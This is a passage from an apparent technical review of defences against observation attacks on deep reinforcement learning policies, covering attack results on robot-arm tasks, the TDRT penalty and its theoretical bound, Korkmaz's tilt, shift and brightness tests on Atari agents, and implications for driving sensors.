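| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD-PPO | WocaR-RL | Action penalty | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
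| Open tap | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 7 |

Training policies to avoid low returns under attack sometimes made the arm easier for an attacker to control. The attacker got the arm to open the tap more successfully with the ATLA and regret-trained RAD-PPO policies than with the undefended one. Penalising changes in the policy's actions worked much better, because it doesn't require guessing the attacker's goal.

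TDRT (time-discounted robust training) penalises such changes most strongly at the start of an episode. Yamabe and colleagues prove that the square of the attacker's extra reward is at most a constant times

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb E\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s_t)\big)\big],$$

whatever the attacker's goal. An early change counts for more because it affects everything that follows. TDRT uses the same weights $\gamma^t$ in its penalty, and its clean returns were on average 28.2% higher than with a uniform penalty. Two of the ten tasks, with gains of 96.5% and 82.5%, account for most of this average. The median gain was about 13%.

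TDRT failed completely on the drawer, although the paper claims superior robustness in all tasks for both TDRT and the uniform penalty. On the drawer task, the attacker scored 4,860, almost as much as a policy trained to close the drawer.

The discount also suits a short task better than a long drive. If a car makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the penalty's weight after one minute is 0.24% of its starting value. The policy doesn't take time as an input, so the protection carries over to later situations that resemble early ones. But a difficult junction that the car reaches only near the end of its route would get very little protection. Yamabe and colleagues did not test driving, and they note that attackers of this kind are less effective on image inputs.

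### A camera that tilts by one degree

Nearly all the defences so far assume that each number in the observation changes only slightly. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari policies with changes closer to ordinary camera faults, including tilted, shifted, blurred and brightened images. These changes used no information about the policy. The tests cover two of the defences, Zhang and colleagues' penalty and RADIAL, in BankHeist and Pong.

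Rotating the image by 1.4° in BankHeist or 3° in Pong, or shifting it by one or two pixels, erased about 99% or more of the gap between a policy's normal score and the game's minimum, for both defended policies and an undefended one. The certificates do not cover such changes. A person would hardly notice a white ball moving one pixel on a black background, but the move changes some pixels by 255 grey levels, and the defences trained for a change of one. On a measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgement, a slight change of perspective in Pong was at a distance of 0.014 from the original image, while a standard optimised attack that did about the same damage was at 0.61.

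More surprisingly, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made a defended policy collapse but barely affected the undefended one. The other settings suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 255. If so, the smallest of these changes is only just larger than 3/255, the size at which Oikarinen and colleagues found that both defences withstood PGD in these two games. PGD tests would then have missed a harmful brightness change that is easy to make.

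Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training produces less robust policies than ordinary training. The results support this only for some changes, particularly brightness. Blurring the images in BankHeist lowered the score of the policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty by 0.3%, and that of the undefended policy by 98%. All three policies failed on tilted and shifted images, so those tests do not favour ordinary training either. The policies had also seen the game only from one fixed position. A driving policy could train on randomly tilted and brightened images, which might help more than any small-budget defence.

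For policies that receive a list of vehicles, the corresponding problem is a vehicle that disappears from the list. Suppose the nearest car is 20 metres ahead, the next is 60 metres ahead, and the sensor misses the nearer car. The first distance in the list jumps from 20 to 60 metres. OARL's training perturbations would change the 20 metres only to between 16 and 24, apart from a small offset. A range wide enough to include the jump to 60 would also include an empty road and a stationary car just ahead, and the policy could hardly drive sensibly if it had to prepare for both at every moment.
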